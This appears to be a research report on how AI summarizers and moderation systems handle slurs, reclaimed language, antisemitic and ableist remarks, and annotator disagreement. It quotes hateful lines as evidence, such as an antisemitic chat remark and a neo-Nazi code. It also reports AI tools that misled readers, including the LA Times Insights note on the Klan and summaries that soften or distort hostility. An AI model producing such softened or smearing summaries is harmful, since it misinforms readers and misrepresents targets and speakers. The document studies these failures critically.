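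With hostile speech, the same error can present a prejudice as fact. In the Young Republicans' chat, Brianna Douglass made a remark about "expecting the Jew to be honest." Summarizing this as "Members discussed a colleague's dishonesty about delegate numbers" would treat her accusation as true and hide that it was about Jews.

The model also confused the speakers in some summaries, although each conversation had only two. A group chat has more speakers to mix up. If a summary attributes a straight manager's line to Al, readers may blame Al instead of the manager.

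A second model can catch some of these mistakes, but it would still miss many. When Ramnath and colleagues asked models to find summaries that confused one speaker with another, GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 71% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 73%. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on summaries with the error and on those without it, so guessing would give 50%.

### The *Los Angeles Times* and the Klan

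In March 2025 the *Los Angeles Times* launched Insights, an AI tool that adds notes to its opinion pieces. One of those pieces was a column by Gustavo Arellano, who wanted the nearby city of Anaheim to remember that it had removed four council members with Ku Klux Klan ties a century earlier.

The Daily Beast's *MAGA Newspaper Owner's AI Bot Defends KKK* reproduces a note that the AI tool Insights added to a column under a banner offering "different views on the topic". According to the note, local histories occasionally present the 1920s Klan as a product of "white Protestant culture" responding to social change "rather than an explicitly hate-driven movement, minimizing its ideological threat." Ryan Mac, a *New York Times* reporter, drew attention to the note, and many journalists read it as a defence of the Klan. The newspaper removed Insights from the column within hours.

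Arellano thought the critics had misread the note, according to Michael Davis, a researcher writing for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). Arellano said the tool hadn't played down the Klan but had noted that some local histories did, which was the point of his column. He was more critical of the other two notes, which he called "wildly out of context". The newsletter The Present Age accepted that the first note was "not technically wrong" but argued that the Klan, of all groups, doesn't need a devil's advocate.

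Arellano's reading fits the sentence better. The note attributed the excuse to local histories and criticized them at the end. But it appeared under a banner for views different from Arellano's, so readers had some reason to take it as an argument against him. The attribution was also vague, since "local historical accounts" could mean a Klan member's memoir or a museum leaflet. A clearer note would have read: "Some local histories describe the 1920s Klan as a reaction to social change, which plays down its racism. Arellano argues that Anaheim should remember what the Klan did."

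People can drop an attribution as easily as a model can. A month later, TheWrap's *The LA Times Has ‘Moved On’ From AI-Driven Bias Meter* described the note as including the phrase that the Klan was not "an explicitly hate-driven movement." This description omits the local histories and the criticism of them, so the excuse reads as the note's own claim.

Naming a source isn't always enough. Futurism describes another note, according to which some people in the region saw no "formal proof" against the Klan. They may have thought so, but readers can't judge that doubt without knowing what evidence there is.

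A disclaimer above the notes explained that no journalist had written them. According to a CNN report listed in the AI Incident Database, the paper's owner didn't know about the Klan note until hours after it appeared. An editor who saw the note on the page before it was published might have noticed how badly it fitted the banner.

### How rewording changes the tone

The best recent evidence on tone comes from news summaries. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) studied the summaries that Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet offer to people reading an article. In February and March 2026, they collected one from each browser for 13,777 articles from 15 American outlets. They then used GPT-5.2 to rate the anger in each article and summary as absent, moderate or strong.

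On average, the browsers toned down the anger in 56.1% of the angry articles and added anger to only 2.3% of the others. Edge toned down 73% of the angry articles, Chrome 53% and Comet 42%. Rating errors may exaggerate these figures, because if GPT-5.2 wrongly rated a calm article as angry, even an accurate summary would seem to have removed the anger. In a small check, GPT-5.2's anger ratings matched human ones only 80% of the time. But all three browsers summarized the same articles, so errors in rating the articles can't explain why Edge toned down so many more than Comet.

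The summaries were mostly accurate. In an average summary, the article supported 82.8% of the sentences and contradicted 2.5%. Checking the facts sentence by sentence won't reveal a change of tone. For example, "Tom objected to the message" is true whether Tom wrote "I'd rather you didn't" or "never call me that again".

As Xia and colleagues point out, calmer news may be good for readers, because angry partisan coverage deepens hostility and drives some people away from politics. But in a private conversation, someone's anger may be the most important thing to report.

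A cooler tone could also make people look worse than they are. The browsers gave 72.7% of the articles with a personal tone a more impersonal summary. Alessa and colleagues found something similar in product reviews, where the most common change was from positive to neutral. Friends show affection through nicknames, emoji and old jokes, and a summarizer that drops these but keeps the insult will make the friends look hostile.

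Across all the tests, the summary's tone differed from the source's 21.86% of the time. When summarizing news interviews, the models turned negative passages neutral and neutral ones negative. One tested remedy makes a model less likely to choose words with negative associations. This might suit summaries of headphone reviews, but in a summary of a racist chat it would make the model more likely to tone down the racism.

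Models are poor at detecting when a summary has changed someone's meaning. In tests by Ramnath and colleagues, GPT-5 did best of four models, with a balanced accuracy of only 55%. The annotators applied a strict standard, so the models may have detected some of the changes they failed to flag but classified them as too small to matter.

### Words that pass judgment

*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compares two one-sentence summaries of the same news story. A person wrote that, according to a study, sellers in South Africa had passed off donkey, water buffalo and goat as burgers and sausages. A model wrote that "a growing scandal" had hit the country. Both sentences may be true, but the word "scandal" influences how readers judge the story.

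In a comparison of 27 systems, from small early models to GPT-4 and Claude, the larger ones often added this kind of interpretation more than human writers did. In political stories, people added it about 53% of the time, and nearly all the larger models exceeded that. Three OpenAI models did most of the judging, and human experts agreed 78% of the time when these models detected an interpretation. All the systems are now old, so the rates may have changed.

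An assistant summarizing a group chat may have to choose between the words "harassment", "abuse", "teasing" and "banter". If it uses "banter" without any evidence from the target, it is taking the speaker's side, even though the word may seem cautious.

Models also add explanations that nobody gave. Ramnath and colleagues illustrate this with a summary in which someone asks for a steak recipe "probably because they were hungry". The additions came mostly at the end, where the model tended to add its own comment. A summary of a hostile chat might end, for example, by concluding that the overall mood was light-hearted.

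None of these summaries included assumptions about a speaker's gender or race, probably because the speakers were labeled only "Human" and "Assistant". The researchers did find such assumptions with another collection of dialogues. When a conversation contains a slur, a wrong guess about who belongs to the targeted group can make a reclaimed use look like an attack, or the reverse.

None of these four studies was designed to test slurs, irony or banter. They cover news, product reviews and conversations with chatbots, so they show which errors to look for but not how often a model would make them with Al's message. The ADL's AI Index came closer because it included summaries of hateful documents, but those documents were not conversations among friends.

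### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI forbids its models to produce slurs and other hateful content about protected groups, and users can't switch that rule off. But the models may refer to hateful content to analyse it, as long as they don't endorse it. They may also summarize, translate or classify hateful text that the user supplies. OpenAI reasons that a summary adds little risk because the user already has the text, and that people need this help for work such as moderation. An assistant could therefore quote Al's slur. It may not add hateful material or fill in missing parts, so if Al had replaced some letters with asterisks, the assistant should probably leave them there.

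In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for an explanation of the phrase "Jews are parasites". A good answer identifies the phrase as extremist propaganda and explains how it dehumanizes people, while a bad answer mentions only that it was a common slogan in the 1930s. The same standard may not apply to every summary, since this user asked for an explanation. Still, the bad answer has the same weakness as the "formal proof" note on Arellano's column, because it reports a claim without helping the reader judge it.

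OpenAI also tells its models not to deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding. Leaving a slur out of a summary for a personnel department would usually break this rule. An operator can override this default with an explicit instruction.

OpenAI wants the model to apply the same standards to similar cases and to consider relevant context. If Mike and Maria hand in the same proof, they should get the same mark, because Maria's sex has no bearing on it. Al's being gay, however, is evidence about what he meant, so a summary of his message will differ from a summary of the same line sent by the straight manager. An assistant can still treat both men alike by reporting the word each used, whom it was about and anything relevant he has said about himself.

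Consistency is harder to achieve across political groups. Xia and colleagues found that the browsers they tested softened 41.2% of the articles that favoured Republicans but only 22.6% of those that criticized Republicans. They suspect the difference comes from how writers express praise and criticism rather than from a bias in the browsers. Whatever the cause, an operator who summarizes chats from rival groups should check for such a gap, because softening one group's hostility more than another's gives that group an advantage.

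On sensitive topics, OpenAI wants models to avoid subjective terms unless they are quoting someone or citing a source. It also rejects false neutrality where there is no real moral doubt, and wants models to say clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong. This guidance doesn't settle whether an assistant may call a remark racist, because people disagree about whether "racist" is an opinion or a description.

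These rules date from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two later revisions, in December 2025 and August 2026. The notes list changes about teenagers, false premises and the limits of what models can do, but none about hateful content, though both revisions also included small edits.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* has a similar role for Claude. Anthropic uses it in training and calls it the final authority on its vision for the model, but says some of its specialized models don't fully fit it. Both companies warn that their models don't always behave as intended, so an operator can't know from either document what a summary will look like.

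### Describing, excusing and condemning

An assistant that has the words, speakers and replies right still has to decide whether to call a remark hateful.

An assistant could describe what people wrote and never label it. It then wouldn't have to guess what anyone meant. Readers may know the writer far better than any model does, and an accurate description lets them use what they know. Even members of the same community often disagree about whether a slur is reclaimed, so a confident label would often be wrong. However, readers may not understand a description if they don't know the history or code behind the words. Description also takes space, and nobody can describe 2,900 pages of messages one by one.

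Another policy is to give the most charitable reading that is still plausible. The people in a summary usually aren't there to defend themselves, and a false accusation of bigotry can get someone fired. In a group of gay friends, most uses of the f-slur are harmless, so the charitable reading will usually be correct. But people who hide contempt behind jokes count on being read charitably. A charitable reading can also be unfair to the target, because saying the speaker was "only joking" can make the target's complaint look oversensitive.

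The opposite policy is to name hatred plainly. A reader who sees only "controversial remarks about a colleague" won't learn that the remarks were about his being Jewish. Such euphemisms misinform the reader and protect the speaker, and the target has as much right to an accurate account as anyone else. However, an assistant that follows this policy may wrongly label people as hateful, especially those who use reclaimed slurs or write in a dialect that models tend to classify as angry.

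The table applies each policy to cases from earlier sections.

| Case | Describe only | Be charitable | Name it plainly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al's line about Tom, with nothing known about Al | Al told Bob that Tom was an f-word, a slur for gay men. | Al joked to Bob that Tom might be gay. | Al made a homophobic remark about Tom. |
| Peter Giunta's answer about the most right-wing candidate | Giunta wrote that he loved Hitler. | Giunta joked about how right-wing the voters were. | Giunta praised Hitler. |
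| The Daily Stormer's pay offer | The site offered $14.88 per article. | The site offered writers a small fee. | The site offered $14.88, a neo-Nazi code. |
| Brianna Douglass on the delegate count | Douglass wrote of "expecting the Jew to be honest." | Douglass questioned a colleague's reliability. | Douglass made an antisemitic remark about a colleague. |

Description works best for Al, because the other two sentences are guesses. It misleads for Giunta, because a reader who sees his words alone will take them literally, even though he did write them. The charitable version conveys the joke but leaves out Hitler. It would be better to quote his answer with the message before it and add that he was apparently joking.

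The summary should explain the $14.88 pay offer, since most readers won't recognize the number. It should also give the context, because $14.88 on a supermarket receipt is only a price. It should quote Douglass's remark and label it antisemitic, because the remark is antisemitic whatever she felt when she wrote it, and the charitable version hides that.

An assistant should first describe what was said and explain anything the reader may not know. It should call a remark racist, antisemitic or homophobic when no other reading is plausible in context, and quote the remark so that readers can judge the label for themselves. Looking for a charitable reading is more useful for checking whether a label is fair than for deciding how to word the summary. If an innocent reading is still plausible, the assistant should report the uncertainty without replacing the slur with a milder word.

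An assistant should also apply a label such as "antisemitic" to the remark rather than the person. A reader can check whether a sentence is antisemitic, but whether its writer is an antisemite depends on what she believes, and judging that requires evidence of whether she was joking or meant it.

### One chat, three summaries

In this invented example, Rafi, Leo, Jo, Dan and Mina are 17 and share a group chat. Leo uses the actual slur, not "f-word".

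1. Rafi posts a photo of the cake he has baked for Jo's birthday, which has collapsed, with a row of crying emoji.
2. Leo replies to him, "Only an f-word would cry over a sponge."
3. Rafi answers, "Takes one to know one," with a laughing emoji.
4. Jo writes, "You two are the worst. I'm still eating it."
5. Leo tells them that a man outside the bakery called him the same word that morning, "and he meant it."
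6. Rafi asks if he is all right and offers to come over.
7. Leo says he is fine, then asks, "Is Dan coming tonight, or is he too straight for us?"
8. Dan posts a thumbs-up.

A summary that smears the group might read:

> Leo repeatedly used a homophobic slur against Rafi, who was in tears over a ruined cake. Jo called them both "the worst". Leo also mocked Dan's sexuality.

Almost every phrase in the summary comes from a real message, but "repeatedly" counts the stranger's slur as one of Leo's, and "in tears" takes the emoji literally. The summary also omits Rafi's joke and his offer to come over, which are the best evidence that the two are friends.

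A summary that launders the conversation might read:

> The friends joked about a birthday cake and discussed tonight's plans. Leo mentioned an unpleasant encounter outside a bakery. Everyone is fine, and Dan is coming.

This sounds kinder, but it hides the one clear case of abuse, a stranger insulting Leo with a slur. "Unpleasant encounter" could just as well mean that someone pushed ahead of him in the queue. Leo said only that he himself was fine, and Dan's thumbs-up might mean that he is coming or just that he liked the joke.

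A fair summary might read:

> Rafi posted a photo of the collapsed cake he had baked for Jo's birthday. Leo replied that only an f-word (a slur for gay men) would cry over a sponge. Rafi answered "Takes one to know one" with a laughing emoji, and Jo joined in. Leo then said that a man had called him the same word that morning and had meant it. Rafi offered to come over, but Leo said he was fine. Leo asked whether Dan was coming tonight or was "too straight for us", and Dan posted a thumbs-up. Leo and Rafi appear to have been joking with each other. It isn't clear whether Dan is coming or what he thought of the remark.

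| | Smearing summary | Laundering summary | Fair summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words used | "A homophobic slur", used "repeatedly" | None | The f-word, with its meaning, and the other remarks that matter |
| Who said them to whom | Leo to Rafi, more than once | Nobody in particular | Leo to Rafi once, and a stranger to Leo |
| How people responded | Rafi cried | Everyone was fine | Rafi joked back, then offered help |
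| What the assistant inferred | Hostility, stated as fact | Good humour, stated as fact | Joking, marked with "appear" |
| What remains unknown | Nothing mentioned | Nothing mentioned | Whether Dan is coming and what he thought |

The fair summary doesn't state that Leo or Rafi is gay. "Takes one to know one" suggests it, but neither has said so. A reader who needs to judge the exchange can draw a conclusion from the quotation.

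This summary is nearly as long as the chat, which would be impractical for a thousand messages. A shorter version could drop the cake first. It should keep the stranger's slur, and if it mentions what Leo called Rafi, it should also keep Rafi's reply.

### If Rafi had objected

Suppose that Rafi's answer in the third message had been "I've told you not to call me that," without the emoji, and that nothing else had changed. The fair summary would become:

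> Rafi posted a photo of the collapsed cake he had baked for Jo's birthday. Leo replied, perhaps as a joke, that only an f-word (a slur for gay men) would cry over a sponge. Rafi answered that he had already told Leo not to call him that. Leo didn't respond, and Jo wrote, "You two are the worst." Leo then said that a man had called him the same word that morning and had meant it. Rafi offered to come over, but Leo said he was fine. Leo asked whether Dan was coming tonight or was "too straight for us", and Dan posted a thumbs-up. It isn't clear whether Dan is coming or what he thought of the remark.

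The assistant should now quote Jo's message. "Jo joined in" was accurate when everyone was laughing, but now she may be brushing off Rafi's complaint or annoyed with Leo. Rafi's offer to come over still shows that he cares about Leo, but he may not have stopped minding the word.

The revised summary doesn't call Leo homophobic. He may have thought Rafi wasn't serious, or he may enjoy upsetting him, and eight messages aren't enough to tell which. But a summary with room for only one sentence about the two of them should include that Leo called Rafi the f-word after Rafi had told him not to. Rafi's objection is one short line early in the chat, so a summarizer could easily skip it.

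### What different readers need

Different people may ask about the original chat, in which Rafi joked back. They need different details, but the facts should stay the same.

| Reader | Summary |
|---|---|
| Leo's mother, who asks whether he is safe | Leo told his friends that a man outside a bakery called him a homophobic slur this morning. A friend offered to come over, and Leo said he was fine. Leo had used the same word to that friend, who joked back. |
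| A moderator, who has to apply a rule on slurs | In message 2, Leo used the f-word to Rafi, who joked back in message 3. In message 5, Leo reported that a stranger had used it against him. In message 7, he asked whether Dan was "too straight for us". Nobody objected in these eight messages. |
| Mina, who missed the chat | Rafi's cake for Jo collapsed, but she's eating it anyway. A man called Leo the f-word this morning, and Leo says he's fine. Leo asked if Dan was coming tonight, and Dan sent a thumbs-up. |

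The mother's version omits "Takes one to know one" and "too straight for us". Either remark could lead her to conclude that Leo is gay, which he may not have told her, and neither helps her find out whether he is safe. The moderator needs message numbers and exact words to check the summary against the chat. Mina already knows how Leo and Rafi talk to each other, so she doesn't need to be told.

If Rafi had objected, all three would need to know. His objection might decide the moderator's case, Leo's mother might want to talk to her son about it, and Mina might otherwise make the same joke that evening.

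Some requests assume a verdict, as when Rafi's father asks why Leo is bullying his son. The assistant can answer that Leo used a slur to Rafi once in these messages, that Rafi joked back and later offered to help Leo, and that the chat doesn't show how Leo treats Rafi elsewhere. It shouldn't list reasons as if the bullying were established.

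## How to test these judgments with members of the communities

In the fair summary of Leo and Rafi's chat, they "appear to have been joking with each other". The only way to find out whether people like Leo and Rafi would accept that description is to ask them. Anyone who asks must also decide how to handle conflicting answers.

### What 21 annotators said about 300 posts

For their April 2026 study, Chance and colleagues recruited annotators through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, three networks for AI researchers. Fifty-four people filled in a screening form, and 21 finished the task. Each person chose the n-word, the f-word or the b-word and labelled 100 posts that contained it. The posts came from Twitter and older hate-speech datasets. The researchers picked posts that a toxicity classifier scored as highly toxic or not toxic, and left out those with middling scores.

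The annotators answered seven questions about each post. For two of the questions, they said whether they would want a moderation system to report the post as hate speech, first if an insider had written it and then if an outsider had. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for each question.

| Question | F-word | B-word | N-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pride reclamation, insular reclamation or neither, if an insider wrote it | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
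| Is the use derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Whom is the slur aimed at? | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Main context, such as a quotation or sarcasm | 0.13 | 0.22 | −0.03 |
| Second context (optional) | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.07 |
| Report it, if an insider wrote it? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Report it, if an outsider wrote it? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

No alpha is above 0.33, and several are at or below chance. The annotators agreed most on whether a use was derogatory.

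The paper gives inconsistent numbers of annotators. One passage lists six for the f-word and nine for the b-word, while another reverses them. The published answer totals fit six for the f-word, nine for the b-word and six for the n-word, so the calculations here use those numbers.

### How far Perspective was from the annotators

Chance and colleagues compared the annotators' answers with Perspective API's score for attacks on identity. For each post, they calculated the absolute difference between the share of annotators who would report it and Perspective's score. They then averaged these differences over the 100 posts for each slur. The percentages in the table come from the published counts of answers.

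| | F-word | B-word | N-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Report it" answers, insider author | 29% | 41% | 24% |
| "Report it" answers, outsider author | 56% | 56% | 54% |
| Average gap from Perspective, insider author | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Average gap from Perspective, outsider author | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

One post says that "this" n-word, in the "-a" form, "DOUBLED DOWN????" The share of annotators who would report it if an insider wrote it was 0.73 lower than Perspective's score. Six people labelled the post, so Perspective's score must have been 0.73 if none of them would report it, or about 0.90 if one would. Two or more would put the score above its maximum of 1. Suppose the score was 0.73, and five of the six would report the same words from an outsider. Perspective's score would stay the same, so the share who would report the post, 0.83, would be only 0.10 higher than the score.

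Chance and colleagues conclude that Perspective scores the n-word as if an outsider had written it. The gap of 0.42 for insiders supports this, since Perspective scored every post with the n-word at least 0.40, although annotators would seldom report such posts from insiders. But the gap of 0.14 for outsiders doesn't show that Perspective could identify which of their posts were hateful. If six people had each said "report it" at random 54% of the time, a system that scored every post 0.54 would have had an average gap of about 0.17. The annotators' agreement on this question was no better than chance, so Perspective could come close to their answers just by giving middling scores.

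### What low agreement can mean

Annotators may disagree because they are missing context. One post called some women the b-word and said they "want a lemonade moment so bad". One annotator took this as a reference to Beyoncé, who made the album *Lemonade*, and another thought it was nonsense. Another post paraphrased a song by the rapper Noname, and a reader who didn't know the song could easily mistake the post for the author's own words.

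Unclear questions can also lower agreement. For many posts, annotators couldn't imagine a reclaimed use of the slur, and some couldn't tell pride reclamation from insular reclamation. For the b-word, they left about 12% of the required answers blank, partly because some posts were about actual dogs. However, the distinction between the two kinds of reclamation explains little of the disagreement, since combining them into one category raised alpha only to 0.10 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word, and lowered it to −0.03 for the n-word.

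Annotators may also disagree because they really do see these words differently. Chance and colleagues interviewed seven of the annotators, two or three for each slur. A trans interviewee didn't reclaim the f-slur and regarded it as belonging to gay men who aren't trans. Another found the English word more "chic" than slurs in their own language, which carried associations of class and caste. Differences like these would remain even if every annotator understood the question and could read the whole thread.

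A researcher could partly separate these causes by asking the same people again a few weeks later, with more context for half of the posts. If people contradict their earlier answers, the question is probably unclear or the post too ambiguous. If they repeat their answers and still disagree with each other, they probably do judge the post differently.

Showing raters more context doesn't always reduce disagreement between insiders and outsiders. In *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), 828 Americans rated posts about eight groups, first without context and then with a comment before and after each post. With the comments, disagreement fell for posts about Asian and Black people but rose for the other six groups. GPT-4o wrote the comments, so real threads might have a different effect.

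### How disagreement limits a model's score

When annotators disagree, even a perfect model can't agree closely with their majority vote. Suppose that on each post, 65.5% of a community would take the same side, with half of the posts leaning towards "reclaimed" and half "not reclaimed". Two members chosen at random would agree about 55% of the time, which gives an alpha of about 0.10, the value Chance and colleagues found for the f-word.

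Suppose a researcher asks six members and uses their majority as the label, settling ties with a coin toss. The label would match the whole community's majority on only 77.3% of the posts. A model that always agreed with the community's majority would be marked wrong on the other 22.7%, and its kappa would be about 0.55. The table shows the results of the same calculation for each slur.

| | Alpha, reclaimed or not | Share of the community on the larger side | Highest kappa a perfect model could expect |
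|---|---|---|---|
| B-word | 0.21 | 73% | 0.87 |
| F-word | 0.10 | 65.5% | 0.55 |
| N-word | −0.03 | About half | About 0 |

These limits are on the high side because the calculation assumes that every post is equally contested. If a few posts are clear and people divide evenly on the rest, the limit is lower for the same alpha.

This affects Chance and Chang's audit, which treated these annotators' majority votes as the correct answers. They report that every system did worst on language that Black communities have reclaimed. But even a perfect model's expected kappa for the n-word would be only about 0, so the audit can't show whether the systems interpret the n-word less accurately than the b-word. Chance and Chang acknowledge that the majority votes they used as labels were not always unanimous, but their conclusion about Black communities needs a stronger warning.

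Some of their results, such as WildGuard flagging nearly every post, don't depend much on the labels. For the b-word, the limit is high enough that a low kappa would be fair evidence against a model.

An audit can estimate the limit directly by hiding one annotator's answers, scoring them against the majority answer of the others, and repeating this for each annotator. If people score 0.10 on this test, a model that scores 0.08 does about as well as a person.

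### How many people to ask

If three of six annotators call a post hateful, the best estimate is that half of the community would. The standard error, the typical error due to which members happened to be asked, is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 6, or about 20 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 90%. With thirty annotators, the standard error falls to about 9 points.

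Most datasets have few annotators per post. The two datasets used in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) average about four and six per text. Suvarna and colleagues collected six ratings per post, but only three from each side. By contrast, *Rating the Raters* (2026) describes a hate-speech corpus in which 70 reference comments each have more than 200 sets of ratings.

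| People asked | Standard error when opinion is evenly divided |
|---|---|
| 3 | 29 points |
| 6 | 20 points |
| 30 | 9 points |
| 200 | 4 points |

If six people label 100 posts, their average answer will be a precise measure of what those six think, but another six might be much stricter. Having the same six people label more posts doesn't solve this problem.

Chance and colleagues say they weren't trying to represent whole communities, and their sample was large enough for their main argument. Disagreement among six people is enough to show that a community doesn't have one opinion, but six is too few to show how opinion is divided within it, especially when all of them were recruited through AI research networks.

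### Four ways to use disagreement

Suppose six gay people and six straight people judge whether Al's line about Tom is hateful, and two of the gay people and five of the straight people say it is. A researcher could turn these votes into an answer in several ways.

| Method | Result for Al's line | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Hateful, by 7 votes to 5 | That most of the gay annotators disagreed |
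| Separate group results | 33% of gay and 83% of straight annotators call it hateful | Whether to remove it |
| Predicted spread | 58% hateful, 42% harmless | Who is on each side |
| A chosen jury of nine gay and three straight people | Harmless, with about 46% calling it hateful | Why the jury has that make-up |

*Majority vote* is simple, but the voting rule can change the conclusion. Chance and colleagues measured the distance between Perspective and the annotators for posts using the n-word with an insider as author. With the same Perspective scores, the distance was 0.74 when a post counted as hate speech only if most annotators would report it, and 0.27 when one annotator was enough.

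Reporting each group's results separately shows who disagrees. In *ModelCitizens*, members of the group a post was about (insiders) disagreed with outsiders on 27.5% of the posts. Suvarna and colleagues call it "missed harm" when outsiders see nothing wrong with a post that insiders find toxic, and "amplified harm" when outsiders object to a post that insiders find harmless. Missed harm was more common for posts about Asian people, and amplified harm for posts about women and about Black, Jewish and LGBTQ+ people. All annotators judged whether a post would be toxic to the group it was about, so outsiders were partly guessing how other people would feel.

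Some of that 27.5% is probably chance. Even if insiders and outsiders had the same views, two panels of three would reach opposite majorities on about 19% of the posts, assuming 80% of people took the same side on each post. That assumption roughly fits the agreement Suvarna and colleagues report. But chance can't explain why outsiders called more posts toxic overall, so part of the difference is real.

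Predicting the spread of opinion, as systems did in the LeWiDi competition, shows how much people disagree. But a moderator who learns that 58% of people would call Al's line hateful still doesn't know whether the other 42% are the people the slur targets.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) makes the choice of judges explicit. It trains a model to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment. The user decides the jury's makeup, for example six women and six men, half of them Black. The system repeatedly draws annotators who fit that description, predicts their ratings and combines them into a verdict. It also shows how each juror would have voted and finds the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the result.

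Eighteen moderators of online communities used the system to choose juries. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the original dataset implied, and these juries changed 14% of the verdicts. The system's average error in predicting individual jurors' ratings was 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for an ordinary classifier.

The jurors' votes are still predictions. If a dataset includes only three trans annotators, the system will reuse those three however many seats the user gives to trans people. A company could also try different juries until one gave the verdict it wanted. Publishing the jury's make-up and the reasons for it would make this easier to notice. A majority vote doesn't avoid the problem, since it lets whoever happened to label the data decide the outcome.

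For slurs, separate results for each group are the best starting point because they show who objects. An operator that has to decide can then choose a jury and defend the choice. For Al's line, it would be reasonable to give gay people most of the seats, since the rule is supposed to protect them.

### Comparing models with disabled people

Some of the most detailed comparisons between models and community members concern ableism, or prejudice against disabled people. Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, collected 200 social media comments, 175 of them ableist. They asked 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled Americans to rate the comments from 1 to 10, and compared these ratings with those of four models and three toxicity classifiers. The table shows the average toxicity ratings for the ableist comments.

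| Rater | Average toxicity |
|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.07 |
| Llama 3.1 | 6.91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.50 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.28 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.01 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.32 |
| Three toxicity classifiers | 3.34 to 4.03 |

Averages can hide large errors on individual comments. Disabled people rated "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" 9.67 for toxicity, while GPT-4 rated it 3.80. Claude and Llama made the opposite error on a comment that named a slur for people with dwarfism and said it hurts them. Disabled people rated the comment 1.33 for ableism, but Claude rated it 6.6 and Llama 6.0. Both models failed to distinguish using a slur from mentioning it, even though the comment said outright that the word was a slur.

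Another 40 disabled people judged the models' explanations and found many of them vague, clinical or condescending. Some objected when Llama called a comment only "potentially condescending". An assistant that explains a slur in a summary could make the same mistake by hedging about a harm that the people affected consider obvious.

Results from one country may not apply to the same community elsewhere. Phutane and Vashistha (2025), in *Disability Across Cultures*, compared 130 disabled people in the United States with 45 in India. The Indian participants rated ableist comments as slightly more toxic (7.13 out of 10, compared with 6.55) and focused more on the speaker's intention and relationship to the listener in their explanations. Four American models rated the comments as more ableist than either group did.

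Phutane and Vashistha also conclude that Indian-built models underrated ableism, but the average ratings only partly support this. Airavata gave the ableist comments an average of 4.01, while Nanda and Gajendra were within 0.1 points of the Indian participants' 6.97. All eight models were more tolerant of the comments in Hindi than in English, so a test in English can't show how a model will treat the same remark in another language.

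A newer study found that disabled people sometimes preferred a model's notes on ableist language to those of their peers. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) had disabled people mark ableist language in seven short stories, then combined their notes into one set per story. More than 100 other disabled people compared these with GPT-4o's notes, without knowing that people had written either set. They agreed with both about equally, at 72.3% on average, but 43.9% preferred GPT-4o's notes overall and 23.4% preferred the human ones.

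This is good evidence that a model can explain ableism in a way that disabled people find useful, but weaker evidence that it judges ableism as they would. GPT-4o had written the stories and drafted the summaries of the human notes, which the researchers then corrected. The participants also judged notes they had already read. One hadn't thought the story was ableist until reading the AI's notes. That person may have learned something, or the notes may have been persuasive without being right. Researchers testing summaries should therefore ask people what they think of a conversation before showing them the model's summary.

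Training on insiders' labels can also help. Suvarna and colleagues found that existing moderation systems matched insiders' verdicts on 63.6% of posts on average, hardly better than the roughly 60% they would have matched by calling every post harmless. A version of Llama trained on the insiders' labels did 5.5% better than the best existing system.

### Asking a model to play a community member

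Recruiting people is slow, so some researchers ask a model to answer as a member of a group. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) gives the model an annotator's profile in a prompt. The model first estimates how a broad group of people would divide over a post, then predicts whether this annotator's group would find it more offensive, less offensive or about the same. In the prompt, "about the same" is the expected answer unless the group reads the post differently. This should discourage the model from predicting a difference just because the profile mentions a trait such as race.

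However, Wang and Morgenstern (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 identities and found that the models misrepresented groups and made their members sound too alike. Making members sound alike would be especially damaging here, because the six people who labelled the n-word disagreed constantly. If a model gave the same answer each time it played a Black annotator, a careless researcher might mistake that consistency for a clear community norm.

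*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) checks simulated annotators in a better way, by comparing them with real ratings from the groups they are supposed to represent. Its data covers gender, age, race and education but not sexual orientation, so it can't show whether a model can stand in for gay people judging the f-word. The researchers also had to drop groups with too few ratings. Simulation would save the most effort for small groups, but those are also the groups for which it is hardest to check.

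In the LeWiDi competition, a person's earlier ratings improved predictions much more than their age or gender did. This suggests that a simulation based on an individual's past answers may work better than one based on a demographic label. Jury learning also uses individuals' past answers. Someone still has to collect those answers from real people. Simulated annotators may help find confusing questions before a study begins, but they shouldn't supply its results.

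### Consent, pay and who speaks for a community

Annotators have to read a lot of abuse. Chance and colleagues warned people about this in the screening form, let them choose which slur to label, gave them about two weeks and encouraged them to take breaks. Anyone could leave at any time. These precautions are sensible, but if the people who find a slur most painful are also the most likely to drop out, the remaining answers will understate the harm it does.

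Pay should reflect how long the work takes. Chance and colleagues paid $45 for 100 posts, each with up to seven questions, and $15 for an interview. Ferrando and colleagues paid MultiPRIDE's annotators about £9.60 an hour. Smith and colleagues paid $4.50 for a survey that took about 18 minutes ($15 an hour) and gave bonuses to people who needed longer, many of whom used assistive technology. They also warn that it is unfair to expect disabled people to keep correcting everyone else's language, even for pay.

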